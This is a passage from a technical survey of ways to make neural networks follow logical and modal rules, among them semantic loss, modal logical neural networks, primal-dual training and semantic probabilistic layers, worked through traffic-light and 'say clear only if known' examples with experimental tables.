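Xu and colleagues prove that semantic loss is the only function, up to a constant factor, that satisfies their full list of axioms. The three axioms above are not enough to prove this, because a loss that depends only on the most likely way to guarantee the rule also satisfies them and differs from semantic loss. Either "the light is not red" (probability 0.1) or "the car does not move" (probability 0.4) guarantees the red-light rule, so this loss would be −log 0.4 = 0.92.

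The axioms that exclude such alternatives are in the paper's appendix. One requires losses to add up over constraints that share no variables. Another requires that, for some constant K, K^(−L) adds up over mutually exclusive constraints. Together, the axioms amount to assuming that K^(−L) is a probability and that the outputs are independent. The theorem shows that these assumptions determine the loss except for its scale. It provides no evidence that the outputs are independent, which other researchers dispute, or that a network trained with the loss will obey the rule.

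A loss that follows the meaning of a formula also enforces any mistakes in it. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can translate written rules into formulas. They describe their example rule as stating that a car can move forward when the light is green and the road is clear, which is a permission. Their formula is (green ∧ clear) → forward, which requires the car to move forward under those conditions. If the outputs are 0.95 for "green", 0.9 for "clear" and 0.1 for "forward", the formula holds with probability 0.23 and the loss is 1.47, so training would push the car to move forward when the rule only permits it. The best model in their tests of complete systems wrote formulas equivalent to the reference on 16 of 18 tasks, but that is little help if the reference itself turns a permission into an obligation.

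Semantic loss handles knowledge conditions no better, because Boolean formulas have no operator for "knows" either. If a system says "clear" with probability 1 and outputs a probability of 0.99 that the way is clear, its loss under the rule "say 'clear' only if the way is clear" is only 0.01, even when a parked van hides part of the road.

### Compiling a rule into a circuit

The number of assignments doubles with each added variable, from 4 for two variables to almost 17 million for 24. Weighted model counting is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Xu and colleagues therefore compile the constraint once, before training, into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates. They then replace each "and" with multiplication and each "or" with addition, and feed in the network's outputs. The circuit's output is the probability that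 the constraint holds, provided the circuit has two properties.

The first is determinism, which means that at most one input of an "or" gate can be true at a time. Probabilities add only for mutually exclusive events. If the red-light rule is written as ¬red ∨ ¬move, addition gives 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, because it double-counts the assignment in which both parts are true. The equivalent formula ¬red ∨ (red ∧ ¬move) is deterministic and gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46.

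The second is decomposability, meaning that the inputs of an "and" gate have no variables in common. Under the independence assumption, the probabilities of such inputs multiply. Without decomposability, multiplying would give "red and red" a probability of 0.81 instead of 0.9.

One pass up the circuit gives the loss and one pass down gives the gradient. Each pass visits every connection once, so the cost is proportional to the size of the circuit. A circuit can be small even if the satisfying assignments are numerous, because it reuses partial results. For "exactly one action", it is enough to go through the actions in order and keep two numbers, the probability that none has been true so far and the probability that exactly one has:

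| After | None | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" (0.7) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| "slow down" (0.2) | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 |
| "drive on" (0.1) | 0.24 × 0.9 = 0.216 | 0.62 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.1 = 0.582 |

The work grows in proportion to the number of actions, whereas the direct formula needs a number of multiplications that grows with its square.

Other constraints have no small circuit, and in the worst case the circuit grows exponentially with the size of the constraint. Compilation works well when variables interact only in small groups. In *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction*, Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024) encountered both cases when they trained a network to generate Super Mario Bros. levels. Whether a pipe is well formed depends on blocks of two by two tiles, so they compiled one small circuit and slid it across the level. Whether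 a player can get from one end of the level to the other depends on the whole level, and encoding that directly was intractable. They instead trained a second network to predict which tiles a player can reach and applied the constraint to its predictions, so the loss is only as reliable as those predictions. On one level, the share of playable results rose from 9.8% to 71.6%.

### Digits, paths and sushi

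Xu and colleagues first tested the loss on unlabelled images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They kept the labels of only 100 training images. The constraint was that each image shows exactly one of ten digits. Adding the loss raised average accuracy over ten runs from 78.46% to 98.38%.

That is a large gain from a constraint that contains almost no information about digits. It comes mainly from the push towards confident decisions on unlabelled images: a penalty on uncertainty, with no logic in it, reached 96.27%. When all the training images had labels, semantic loss made no noticeable difference. (A fuzzy-logic version of the constraint gave no usable training signal at all.)

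The other two experiments used labelled data and much harder constraints. In one, the network received a four-by-four grid with a third of its edges missing and had to mark the edges of the shortest path between two points. The constraint was that the marked edges form a path between those points. The dataset had 1,600 examples. In the other, the network received a person's ranking of six types of sushi and had to rank four more, using 16 outputs of the form "item i is in position j". The constraint was that the outputs form a ranking, which only 24 of the 65,536 possible assignments do. The data came from 5,000 people. The table gives percentages on test data.

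| Task and training | Single outputs correct | Whole output valid | Whole output correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, without semantic loss | 85.91 | 6.99 | 5.62 |
| Paths, with semantic loss | 83.14 | 69.89 | 28.51 |
| Sushi, without semantic loss | 75.78 | 2.72 | 1.01 |
| Sushi, with semantic loss | 72.43 | 55.28 | 13.59 |

Semantic loss made valid outputs ten times as common for paths and twenty times as common for rankings, but 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings were still invalid. One reason is that a rule can be probable and still fail when the outputs are rounded. If "red" and "move" each have probability 0.55, the red-light rule holds with probability 0.70, but rounding sets both to true, which violates the rule.

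Validity also improved more than correctness, so the share of valid paths that were correct fell from about 80% without semantic loss to about 41% with it. Any path between the two points satisfies the constraint, so the loss does not help find the shortest one.

### Fewer invalid outputs, and a way around the rule

Semantic loss depends on the total probability of the valid outputs and ignores how that probability is divided among them. Ahmed and colleagues add a second penalty, the entropy of the network's distribution over the valid outputs alone:

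H = −Σ P(y | α) log P(y | α),

where the sum runs over the assignments y that satisfy α. Entropy measures uncertainty and is zero when a single valid output has all the probability. For the red-light rule, the three valid assignments have conditional probabilities of 0.78, 0.13 and 0.09, and the entropy is 0.67 out of a possible 1.10. Another pass through the same circuit computes it.

With this addition, valid paths on the grid rose from 69.9% to 91.6%, and valid sushi rankings from 69.8% to 96.0% (semantic loss alone did better on sushi here than in 2018). Fully correct paths rose only from 28.5% to 30.1%, and fully correct rankings from 15.0% to 18.2%. On a harder task, finding the easiest route across a 12-by-12 terrain map from the game Warcraft II, 56.9% of routes were valid without any constraint, 67.4% with semantic loss and 69.8% with both penalties.

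Ahmed and colleagues also compared semantic loss with a fuzzy penalty based on the product t-norm. The networks had to find entities and relations in text, and the constraint limited which types of entity each relation can connect. On texts of mixed genres with 15 labelled examples per relation, the F1 score was 15.1 without the constraint, 21.8 with the fuzzy penalty and 27.4 with semantic loss. On scientific texts, the fuzzy penalty was marginally ahead in two of the seven comparisons, although Ahmed and colleagues report that semantic loss did better throughout.

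One of the constraints on the game levels was "if this tile is the top left of a pipe, the tile below it is the left side of a pipe". When Ahmed and colleagues gave the penalty a large weight, the network stopped drawing pipes, which satisfies every rule of this form because the condition is never met. They solved this by letting the network learn to draw levels first and then raising the weight gradually. The share of valid levels rose from 47.6% to 83.2%, while the average number of pipe tiles fell from 7.8 to 6.4. The same problem matters more for duties such as "Say 'clear' only if the way is clear", which a system that never speaks always satisfies.

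### Text generators

A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, on the basis of all the earlier ones. Its outputs are therefore far from independent, and even the probability that a certain token appears at a certain position is #P-hard to compute. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, replace the exact count with an approximation around one sampled text:

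1. Sample a sequence from the model.
2. At each position, substitute every possible token in turn, and compute the probability of each altered sequence.
3. From these numbers, work out how probable each token is at that position if the rest of the sequence stays fixed.
4. Treat the positions as independent with these probabilities, and run them through the circuit.

The result is the probability that the constraint holds for texts close to the sample. The approximation of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, had an entropy of about 35 bits, compared with 81 for GPT-2 itself. Each training step therefore covers only a small part of what the model could write.

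The gains were moderate. A network that fills in Sudoku grids with ten empty cells solved 28.2% of them, up from 22.4%. In the Warcraft task, a network that draws the route step by step produced valid routes 79.0% of the time, up from 76.6%.

The experiment on GPT-2 used a real prohibition, a list of slurs and swear words that must not appear. The researchers generated 25 continuations for each prompt and used an automatic classifier to check whether at least one was toxic. At least one was toxic for 34.1% of prompts with the original model, 14.1% after fine-tuning on the model's own non-toxic text, and 9.8% when the new loss was added to that fine-tuning. Blocking the listed words outright in the original model guaranteed that it followed the rule but reduced the figure only to 27.9%, because most of the toxicity did not depend on those words.

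### Consistent answers from language models

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, avoid the approximation by asking the model separate yes-or-no questions. For example, they use the probability that the model answers "yes" to "Is an albatross a bird?" as the probability that an albatross is a bird. They then apply exact semantic loss to rules that connect several such facts. Compiling a rule and computing its loss takes 2.5 milliseconds.

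Their rules resemble epistemic logic's K principle and its requirement that beliefs be consistent. Llama 2 70B failed the consistency requirement by answering "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?".

Calanzone and colleagues fine-tuned the version with 7 billion parameters on simple facts and implications. In the table, "facts" is an F1 score, "implication" is the share of implications that the answers satisfy, and "negation" is the share of statements that the model answers differently from their negations. The average includes these and three other consistency scores. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

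| Model and training | Facts | Implication | Negation | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no fine-tuning | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 52.3 |
| 70B, no fine-tuning | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 44.9 |
| 7B, cross-entropy on facts | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 116.9 |
| 7B, semantic loss, implication only | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 67.2 |
| 7B, semantic loss, negation only | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 62.2 |
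| 7B, semantic loss, both | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 62.2 |

Trained on both kinds of rule, the small model became more consistent than a model ten times its size. The model trained only on implications gave a statement and its negation the same answer 99% of the time. It had learned the implication rules almost perfectly but got worse at the negation rule, which its loss left out. A system trained on a list of norms may likewise get worse at following norms that aren't on the list. The newer Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 0.52 to 0.78 on average.

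As with the digits, semantic loss helps less when labels are plentiful. In a separate test on an older question-answering model, semantic loss raised consistency with implications from 0.83 to 0.99 when training included few facts, while cross-entropy lowered it to 0.72. When training included three quarters of the facts, both methods reached 0.98.

Deshmukh and Gupta (2026), in *On Semantic Loss Fine-Tuning Approach for Preventing Model Collapse in Causal Reasoning*, report a larger effect. They fine-tuned a small Gemma 3 model to answer questions about which events cause which. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model always answered "yes" and was right 27.7% of the time. Adding what they call semantic loss raised this to 70.4%, but the model had scored 70.1% before any fine-tuning. Their extra term is also minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, which is cross-entropy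 again with a small additional weight. It does not count assignments, so the result is not evidence for semantic loss in Xu's sense.

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary language-model training is a special case of semantic loss. The constraint is that every token matches the text, and its semantic loss is the usual cross-entropy. Only one of the 2ⁿ assignments for n tokens satisfies this constraint, whereas three of the four assignments satisfy the red-light rule. A network that outputs 0.5 for everything therefore satisfies the red-light rule with probability 0.75, so the car's 0.46 is worse than chance.

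Richardson and colleagues measure how demanding a constraint is by taking the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of assignments that satisfy it. This gives n bits for the text and 0.42 bits for the red-light rule. They doubt that replacing cross-entropy with looser rules would give a stronger training signal, but they have not trained a model to test this. Cross-entropy alone does not seem to produce consistency either. They tested 12 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families that had not been trained on such rules. The models did better than chance at separating statements from their negations in only 16% to 23% of cases. On implications such as "if a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal", the share fell from 80% for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 45% for the largest one tested.

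## Modal losses: obligation and knowledge over possible worlds

A modal loss keeps □ and ◇ in the formula and evaluates it over several situations at once. This makes little difference for a bare obligation. If a designer asserts □(red → ¬move) everywhere, the loss is zero when every accessible situation obeys the rule, and Sulc points out that a plain sum or average over the same situations is also zero then. The operators matter for statements that nobody can check from one situation, such as "the car may move", "the system does not know whether the way is clear" and "A knows that B knows".

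The second example had three situations: an open road, a van with nobody behind it, and a van hiding a pedestrian. Suppose there is also a control centre with a sensor in the road surface, which detects whether anyone is on the road but not whether a van is parked there. On the open road, the car's system and the centre both know that the way is clear. But the centre doesn't know that the system knows, because as far as the centre can tell, a van may be blocking the car's camera. If the centre also gets a picture of the street, it will know that the system knows, although nothing on the road has changed and both already knew that the way was clear.

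A designer also cannot store a separate degree of "known" for each fact and combine the degrees. One of Sulc's warehouse robots knows that there are four boxes on eight shelves. If it sees that three shelves are empty, the four boxes must be on the other five. It then knows that at least one of any two of those shelves is occupied, but it does not know that either particular shelf is occupied.

### One network per world

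Early neural systems for modal logic took the relation between worlds as given. d'Avila Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay, in *A Connectionist Inductive Learning System for Modal Logic Programming* (2002), translated a modal program into a group of small networks, one for each world. The programmer writes the rules that hold in each world and lists which worlds are accessible from which. Extra neurons then connect the networks:

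- If □q is active in one world, it activates q in every accessible world.
- If ◇s is active, it activates s in one accessible world, chosen arbitrarily.
- If q is active in every accessible world, an "and" neuron activates □q.
- If s is active in some accessible world, an "or" neuron activates ◇s.

In their example, worlds 2 and 3 are accessible from world 1. World 1 has the rules "if ◇s, then r" and "if r, then □q", world 2 has the fact s, and world 3 has the rule "if q, then ◇p". The fact s in world 2 activates ◇s in world 1, which activates r and then □q. This activates q in worlds 2 and 3, and q then activates ◇p in the network for world 3. In a Kripke model, ◇p would be false in world 3 because the program lists no world as accessible from it.

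Backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, can adjust the rules inside each world from examples. It cannot adjust the relation between worlds, because the neurons between worlds switch abruptly from 0 to 1, so their slope is zero. In *Connectionist modal logic*, d'Avila Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay (2007) proved that the translation is sound and that the computation terminates for well-behaved programs. These guarantees are enough if the designer knows the relation, but it is often hard to write down which situations a camera can tell apart.

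### A relation with degrees

*Modal Logical Neural Networks* (Sulc, 2025) replaced the fixed connections with a learnable matrix A, and Sulc and Naddour revised the design in 2026. The entry A[w, w′] is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which world w′ is accessible from world w. If there are few worlds, each entry can have its own logit. Otherwise, a network can compute the entries from features of the two worlds, even for worlds that were not in the training data.

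Sulc's later tutorial computes the connectives with the Łukasiewicz operators:

¬a = 1 − a
a ∧ b = max(0, a + b − 1)
a ∨ b = min(1, a + b)
a → b = min(1, 1 − a + b)

The modal operators follow from these. □ applies the implication to each world and takes the minimum, and ◇ applies "and" to each world and takes the maximum. With results kept between 0 and 1:

□φ(w) = min over w′ of (1 − A[w, w′] + φ(w′))
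◇φ(w) = max over w′ of (A[w, w′] + φ(w′) − 1)

A fully accessible world contributes φ's truth degree there. A world with accessibility 0 contributes at least 1 to the minimum and at most 0 to the maximum, so it has no effect.

In the traffic example, Sulc starts with a relation that is too lenient. From a, where the car is waiting at a red light, the relation permits continuing to wait to degree 1.0, driving off on green to 0.9 and driving through on red to 0.6.

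| Next situation | Permission from a | red → ¬move | Term for □(red → ¬move) | move | Term for ◇move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: still waiting at red | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| b: driving off on green | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| c: driving through on red | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |

The smallest term for the rule is 0.4, so the rule holds to a degree of 0.4. The largest term for ◇move is 0.9, so moving is permissible to a degree of 0.9.

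A plain minimum passes a gradient to only one term. Sulc therefore uses smooth versions with a temperature τ, usually 0.1:

smin(x) = −τ log Σ e^(−xᵢ/τ)
smax(x) = τ log Σ e^(xᵢ/τ)

For the traffic example, they give 0.400 and 0.905, very close to the exact values. Situation c, which breaks the rule, receives 99.7% of the rule's gradient.

### Truth bounds and the contradiction loss

Each statement can have two truth values instead of one. The lower bound L is the degree to which the evidence supports the statement, and the upper bound U is one minus the degree to which the evidence rules it out. A statement with no evidence either way has L = 0 and U = 1.

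For □φ, the lower bound is the smooth minimum of the terms, and the upper bound is a weighted average with most of the weight on the smallest terms. The exact minimum always lies between these bounds, because the smooth minimum is never above it and an average is never below it. The red-light rule has bounds of 0.400 and 0.402. For ◇φ, the upper bound is the smooth maximum, and the lower bound is a weighted average with most of the weight on the largest terms. The formula ◇move has bounds of 0.886 and 0.905.

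Asserting that a formula is true gives a loss of 1 − U, its distance from being true, and asserting that it is false gives a loss of L. Crossed bounds give a loss of max(0, L − U). For example, if a camera supports "the way is clear" to 0.8 and a radar rules it out to 0.7, then L = 0.8, U = 0.3 and the loss is 0.5. This crossed-bounds loss penalises contradictory evidence but not missing evidence. The loss for asserting a formula is a special case of it, because asserting a formula amounts to setting its lower bound to 1.

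Sulc's 2025 design also passes conclusions from □φ back to individual worlds by raising the lower bound of φ to that of □φ in every world with accessibility above zero. This bound is too high for worlds that are only partly accessible. Suppose the red-light rule holds to degree 0.97 because driving through on red is permissible only to degree 0.03. The step would then give "red → ¬move" a lower bound of 0.97 in situation c, where it is false. The formula for □ justifies a bound of only 0.97 + 0.03 − 1 = 0. The training loop in the later tutorial omits this step.

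### The cost of smoothness

The smooth minimum is never above the exact one, and with n terms it is at most τ log n below it. To see why, let m be the smallest term. The sum in the formula is then at least e^(−m/τ) and at most n times that. Taking −τ log of both gives

m − τ log n ≤ smin(x) ≤ m.

The error is 0.11 when three worlds tie for the minimum, and it can reach 0.1 × log 70 = 0.42 with the 70 ways of placing the warehouse boxes. Suppose a robot considers only one placement possible, and shelf 1 is occupied in it, so the robot knows that the shelf is occupied. Shelf 1 is empty in 35 of the excluded placements, and each of these contributes a term of 1, as does the possible one. Smooth □ is therefore 1 − 0.1 × log 36 = 0.64 instead of 1.

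Sulc lowers τ from 0.1 to 0.02 during training, which limits the error to 0.085. Keeping the error below 0.05 requires a τ of about 0.012 for 70 worlds and 0.0036 for a million. But a low τ gives nearly all of the gradient to the worst world. Errors also add up when operators are nested, so "A knows that B knows" can be off by twice as much as "B knows".

Smooth □ can understate knowledge but never overstates it, which is the safer error for a system that may speak only if it knows. Smooth ◇ errs only in the other direction, so it can overstate permission. For example, if the car moves in all 70 next situations and none of them is permissible, ◇move should be 0, but at τ = 0.1 it is 0.42.

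### Changing what is permitted

Sulc trains on the red-light rule by asserting it at world a and letting gradient descent adjust only the permission to drive through on red. The rule initially holds to degree 0.40, so the loss is 0.60. Training lowers the permission from 0.6 to about 0.03, where it stops because the loss uses the upper bound, which reaches 1 slightly before the permission reaches 0. The rule then holds to degree 0.97, and driving off on green is still permissible to degree 0.90.

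The training corrected the model of what is permitted, which had been too lenient. Situation c still contains a car driving through on red, and no network that controls a car took part in the training. The corrected model is useful for judging drivers, but it does not make them drive better.

To change behaviour, the loss must depend on the outputs of the network that acts, and the relation must stay fixed while that network learns. Sulc's 2025 paper describes this as the deductive mode, in which the relation is given and the gradient goes to the network that proposes the truth values. Learning the relation is the inductive mode. For the car, a designer could first learn or write down the permissions and then add the penalty

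Σ π(w′) · (1 − A[a, w′]),

where π(w′) is the probability that the car's network gives to each next situation. Suppose these probabilities are 0.3 for waiting, 0.1 for driving off on green and 0.6 for driving through on red. With permissions of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.03, the penalty is 0 + 0.01 + 0.58 = 0.59. Training lowers it by moving probability away from driving through on red.

If the permissions are still trainable at this stage, training could also reduce the penalty by raising the permission for c, making whatever the car does permissible. The written rule counteracts this at red lights, but nothing counteracts it where no rule applies. Sulc notes that an entry that no axiom tests keeps its initial value, so a high permission can mean either that the evidence never contradicted it or that there was no evidence.

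The second example carries the same risk. Suppose the system says "clear" when a van blocks its view. The situation with a pedestrian is fully accessible, so "knows that the way is clear" has degree 0, and the rule "say 'clear' only if you know it is" has a loss of 1. Training can reduce this loss by making the system stop speaking or by lowering the accessibility of the situation with the pedestrian. In the second case, the system "knows" that the way is clear because its model no longer includes the pedestrian.

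### When no world is accessible

In the extreme case, training removes every accessible world. All the terms for □ are then at least 1, so everything is obligatory (or known, if □ stands for knowledge) and nothing is permissible. Forbidding every next situation therefore satisfies the red-light rule perfectly. A loss that only asserts □ formulas can reward lowering entries of the relation, but never raising them.

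Seriality excludes this case. A designer can express seriality as a loss by asserting ◇⊤, where ⊤ is a statement that is always true, so ◇⊤ means "some next situation is permissible". The loss is 1 − ◇⊤.

The smooth version of this penalty is weak because smooth ◇ overstates. A completely empty relation over about 22,000 worlds has a ◇⊤ of 0.1 × log 22,000 = 1, so it incurs no penalty. The gradient also mainly raises whatever is already most permissible. If there is a pedestrian on a crossing, and the relation permits waiting to degree 0.1 and driving onto the crossing to degree 0.5, about 98% of the gradient raises the permission to drive on. In Sulc's traffic study, adding the penalty to the loss made the forbidden move permissible again in three of five runs. Sulc avoided this by setting the entries for forbidden moves to zero before computing ◇⊤, so that only waiting could satisfy it.

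Exact seriality still requires only that each world have at least one accessible world. If "still waiting" is the only acceptable next situation, waiting is obligatory and driving off on green is forbidden. To prevent this, the designer has to assert permissions such as ◇move or supply examples of acceptable driving.

For knowledge, statements of ignorance do this work. "The system does not know whether the way is clear" is ◇clear ∧ ◇¬clear. It requires one accessible situation in which the way is clear and another in which it is not. The cost is

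(1 − ◇clear) + (1 − ◇¬clear),

which is 2 for an empty relation. Asserting it for the blocked view makes the situation with the pedestrian accessible again. Such statements also need a counterweight, because a relation in which every world is accessible satisfies all of them that can be true. When Sulc trained the warehouse robots' relations only on "I know" reports, the relations became empty, and when the reports were all "I do not know", they became full. The two kinds of report together determined the relation.

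The axioms for knowledge are no substitute. Axiom T excludes an empty relation, but it allows one in which each world is accessible only from itself. This relation also satisfies 4, 5 and D, and under it the system knows p whenever p is true. The knowledge operator then has no effect, and a lucky guess again satisfies the rule for the second example.

One of the penalties in Sulc's 2025 design even pushes towards this relation. To encourage axiom 4, it sums max(0, (A·A)[w, w′] − A[w, w′]) over all pairs of worlds, where A·A is the matrix product. The product adds up all two-step routes between two worlds, whereas axiom 4 depends only on whether such a route exists. For three worlds that the system cannot tell apart, each entry of A is 1 and each entry of A·A is 3, so the total penalty is 18, although the relation satisfies axiom 4 perfectly. The penalty is zero if each world is accessible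 only from itself. The later tutorial avoids the problem by checking the condition separately for each set of three worlds.

### Logical omniscience

Even with the right relation, □ describes knowledge that no machine or person could have. Besides the K principle, every Kripke model of knowledge obeys what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls necessitation, which means that the agent knows every logical truth. Together the two principles make the agent logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of what it knows, however long the proof.

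This makes the condition too easy to meet for a rule about speaking, because the operator depends on what can be inferred from the image, whether or not the network has inferred it. Suppose a shop window reflects the area behind the van, and the reflection shows that nobody is there. The way is then clear in every situation that could produce this image, so "the system knows that the way is clear" is true, even if the network never learned to use reflections and said "clear" by chance.

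Truth degrees loosen the K principle a little, but not in a helpful way. Suppose one situation is accessible to degree 0.5 and no other is accessible at all. If p has degree 0.5 there and q has degree 0, then □p = 1 and □(p → q) = 1, but □q is only 0.5. This gap comes from the arithmetic of partial truth, not from the difficulty of the inference, and it disappears when p and q are each fully true or fully false. If q is at least as true as p in every world, □q is at least as high as □p.

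Philosophers have not found an easy solution to logical omniscience. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, examined three influential responses. He argued that both of Hintikka's fail, and that Cresswell's can be repaired but then becomes a theory in which knowledge is a relation to sentences. Defenders of possible worlds often criticise theories of that kind.

### Continuous situations

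A matrix requires a list of worlds and grows with the square of their number, but positions and speeds vary continuously. Sulc (2026), in *Continuous Modal Logical Neural Networks*, replaces the matrix with learned equations of motion that include random noise. The system simulates many random paths from a given situation, and the situations along them count as accessible. □ is a smooth worst case over the paths, and ◇ is a smooth best case. Without the noise there would be only one path, so "all paths" would mean the same as "some path".

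Seriality holds because every simulation produces at least one path. For knowledge, the paths start from the true situation, and for belief, they start from the situation the agent believes it is in. Obligation uses equations trained to keep the paths within a permissible region. Each path includes its starting point, which suits knowledge because what is known must be true now. But if the paths for obligation also start from the actual situation, "do not be on the crossing" would not count as an obligation for a car that has already stopped there, exactly when the car is violating it.

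The continuous □ can also overstate safety, which the smooth minimum over a list of worlds cannot do. It averages over the N paths:

−τ log((1/N) Σ e^(−gᵢ/τ)),

where gᵢ is roughly the lowest score on path i, positive if the statement holds throughout and negative if it fails somewhere. Suppose "the car hits nobody" scores −1 on paths with a crash and +1 on all others. At τ = 0.1, the result is positive, meaning that the rule counts as satisfied, once fewer than about one path in 22,000 ends in a crash. Sulc acknowledges that the method can miss rare catastrophic paths and proves it sound only for this measure of risk, not for □ in the Kripke sense.

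## Building a rule into the network instead of penalising violations

Truth degrees, semantic loss and modal losses all penalise rule violations. A prohibition should hold on every input, including images outside the training data, but a penalty cannot guarantee this. Some researchers therefore change the network's output layer, or the step that turns its scores into a decision, so that no output can break the rule.

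### What a penalty weight buys

Suppose the training data come from human drivers, and one of them drove through a red light. The label for that image is "move", so the task pulls the output m towards 1 while the rule pulls it towards 0. With a squared task loss and a penalty of λm, training minimises

(1 − m)² + λm.

The slope of this total is −2(1 − m) + λ. If λ is below 2, the minimum is at m = 1 − λ/2, so some violation remains. If λ is 2 or more, the minimum is at m = 0. If the penalty is λm² instead, the slope is −2(1 − m) + 2λm and the minimum is at m = 1/(1 + λ), which is above 0 for any finite λ.

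| λ | m with penalty λm | m with penalty λm² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 99 | 0 | 0.01 |

The squared penalty flattens out near zero, so removing the last bit of violation barely reduces it, while the task loss still rises at a rate of nearly 2. Logarithmic losses also leave some violation. When the light is certainly red, the rule holds with probability 1 − m, so the semantic loss is −log(1 − m). Adding this with weight λ to a cross-entropy of −log m again puts the minimum at m = 1/(1 + λ).

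If the car rounds its outputs at 0.5, m only has to be below 0.5, and any λ above 1 achieves that here. But this calculation optimises m for a single image. A real network uses the same weights for all images, so lowering "move" on one can raise it on another. The penalty also acts only during training, so on a new image only what the network has learned keeps m low.

### Letting the weight rise

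Designers usually choose the penalty weight λ by training with several values and comparing the results. In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that the outcome depends strongly on this choice and can suffer when the task and the rule compete. Their method estimates the typical size of violations during training and increases the penalty's weight as that estimate shrinks.

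Starting with a very high weight can also do harm. In *Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) need each output m to be exactly 0 or 1, so they add a penalty of t(m − m²), which is zero only at those two values. If the weight t is too large, training can get stuck at the wrong value. With the task loss (1 − m)², for example, m = 0 becomes a stationary point at t = 2, although the total loss is zero at m = 1. They therefore raise t gradually until the outputs are exact.

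The value λ = 2 in the table is the rate at which the task loss falls when the car starts to break the rule. A linear penalty removes the violation once λ is at least that high, but nobody knows the figure in advance for a real network. Primal-dual training searches for it by alternately changing the network's weights to lower the total loss and raising λ in proportion to the remaining violation. If each update adds m to λ in the example, λ goes from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, while m falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. After seven updates, m is below 0.01. With the squared penalty and updates that add m² to λ, reaching that point would take roughly 330,000 updates.

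*A Primal-Dual Formulation for Deep Learning with Constraints* (Nandwani, Pathak and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to language tasks, with a separate λ for each rule. A rule's violation is one minus its truth degree, summed over the training examples. If training converges, no training example violates a rule, because otherwise λ would still be rising, but new examples may still violate them.

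In their most successful experiment, a network assigned types to people, places and things, under about 557,000 rules such as "nothing is both a library and a camera". With 5% of the training data, violations fell from 22,715 to 25, and accuracy (mean average precision) rose from 68.6 to 80.1. The full training set had the same defect as the driver's label, with 634,544 violations among the labels of 294,781 entities. A fixed weight did about as well after an extensive search, so the main benefit of primal-dual training is avoiding that search. The fixed weight did best when set to the average of the weights that primal-dual training had found.

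*Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* (2020) reports that similar training greatly reduced violations in predictions for energy networks and in decisions that must not discriminate. However, *Sufficiently Accurate Model Learning for Planning* (2021) shows a training run in which λ grows while the network fails to meet a constraint, and warns that the task loss can rise until the network meets it again. If no network can meet the constraint, λ keeps rising indefinitely.

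### Giving forbidden outputs probability zero

For a strict prohibition, even 25 violations are too many. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace the network's last layer with one that computes

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(y) / Z(x).

Here q(y | x) is the probability the network gives assignment y for input x, and c(y) is 1 if y satisfies the rule and 0 if it does not. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of q · c over all assignments, makes the results add up to 1. With 0.9 for "red" and 0.6 for "move", the layer lowers the probability of "red, move" from 0.54 to 0 and divides the others by 0.46. This gives 0.78 for "red, do not move", 0.13 for "not red, move" and 0.09 for "not red, do not move". The forbidden combination gets probability 0 whatever the scores are, even in an untrained network.

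The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability Z, but the training loss here includes +log Z. For the label "red, do not move", the loss is −log 0.36 + log 0.46 = 1.022 − 0.777 = 0.245. This loss depends only on how the correct output scores relative to the other valid ones, so training does not push the scores under the layer towards following the rule. If someone later removed the layer, the network might break the rule often. A label that breaks the rule has probability 0 and an infinite loss, so the example of the driver who ran the red light must be removed from the training data.

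Ahmed and colleagues compile the rule into a circuit, as for semantic loss, to avoid listing all assignments. They represent q as a second circuit, which need not treat the outputs as independent, and multiply the two circuits. The computation takes time at most proportional to the product of their sizes.

A simpler version uses only the rule's circuit, and the network supplies the weights on its "or" gates. For the car, the first gate chooses between "not red" and "red, do not move", with weights of, for example, 0.2 and 0.8. Under "not red", a second gate chooses between moving and not moving, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The resulting probabilities are 0.8 for not moving at a red light, 0.14 for moving without a red light and 0.06 for not moving without a red light. "Red, move" has probability 0 because no path through the circuit leads to it.

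Ahmed and colleagues compared the layer with penalties on three tasks used to test semantic loss: grid paths, sushi rankings and Warcraft routes. The table shows the percentage of outputs that were entirely correct.

| Task | No constraint | Semantic loss | Semantic loss and entropy | Semantic probabilistic layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | 5.6 | 28.5 | 30.1 | 37.6 |
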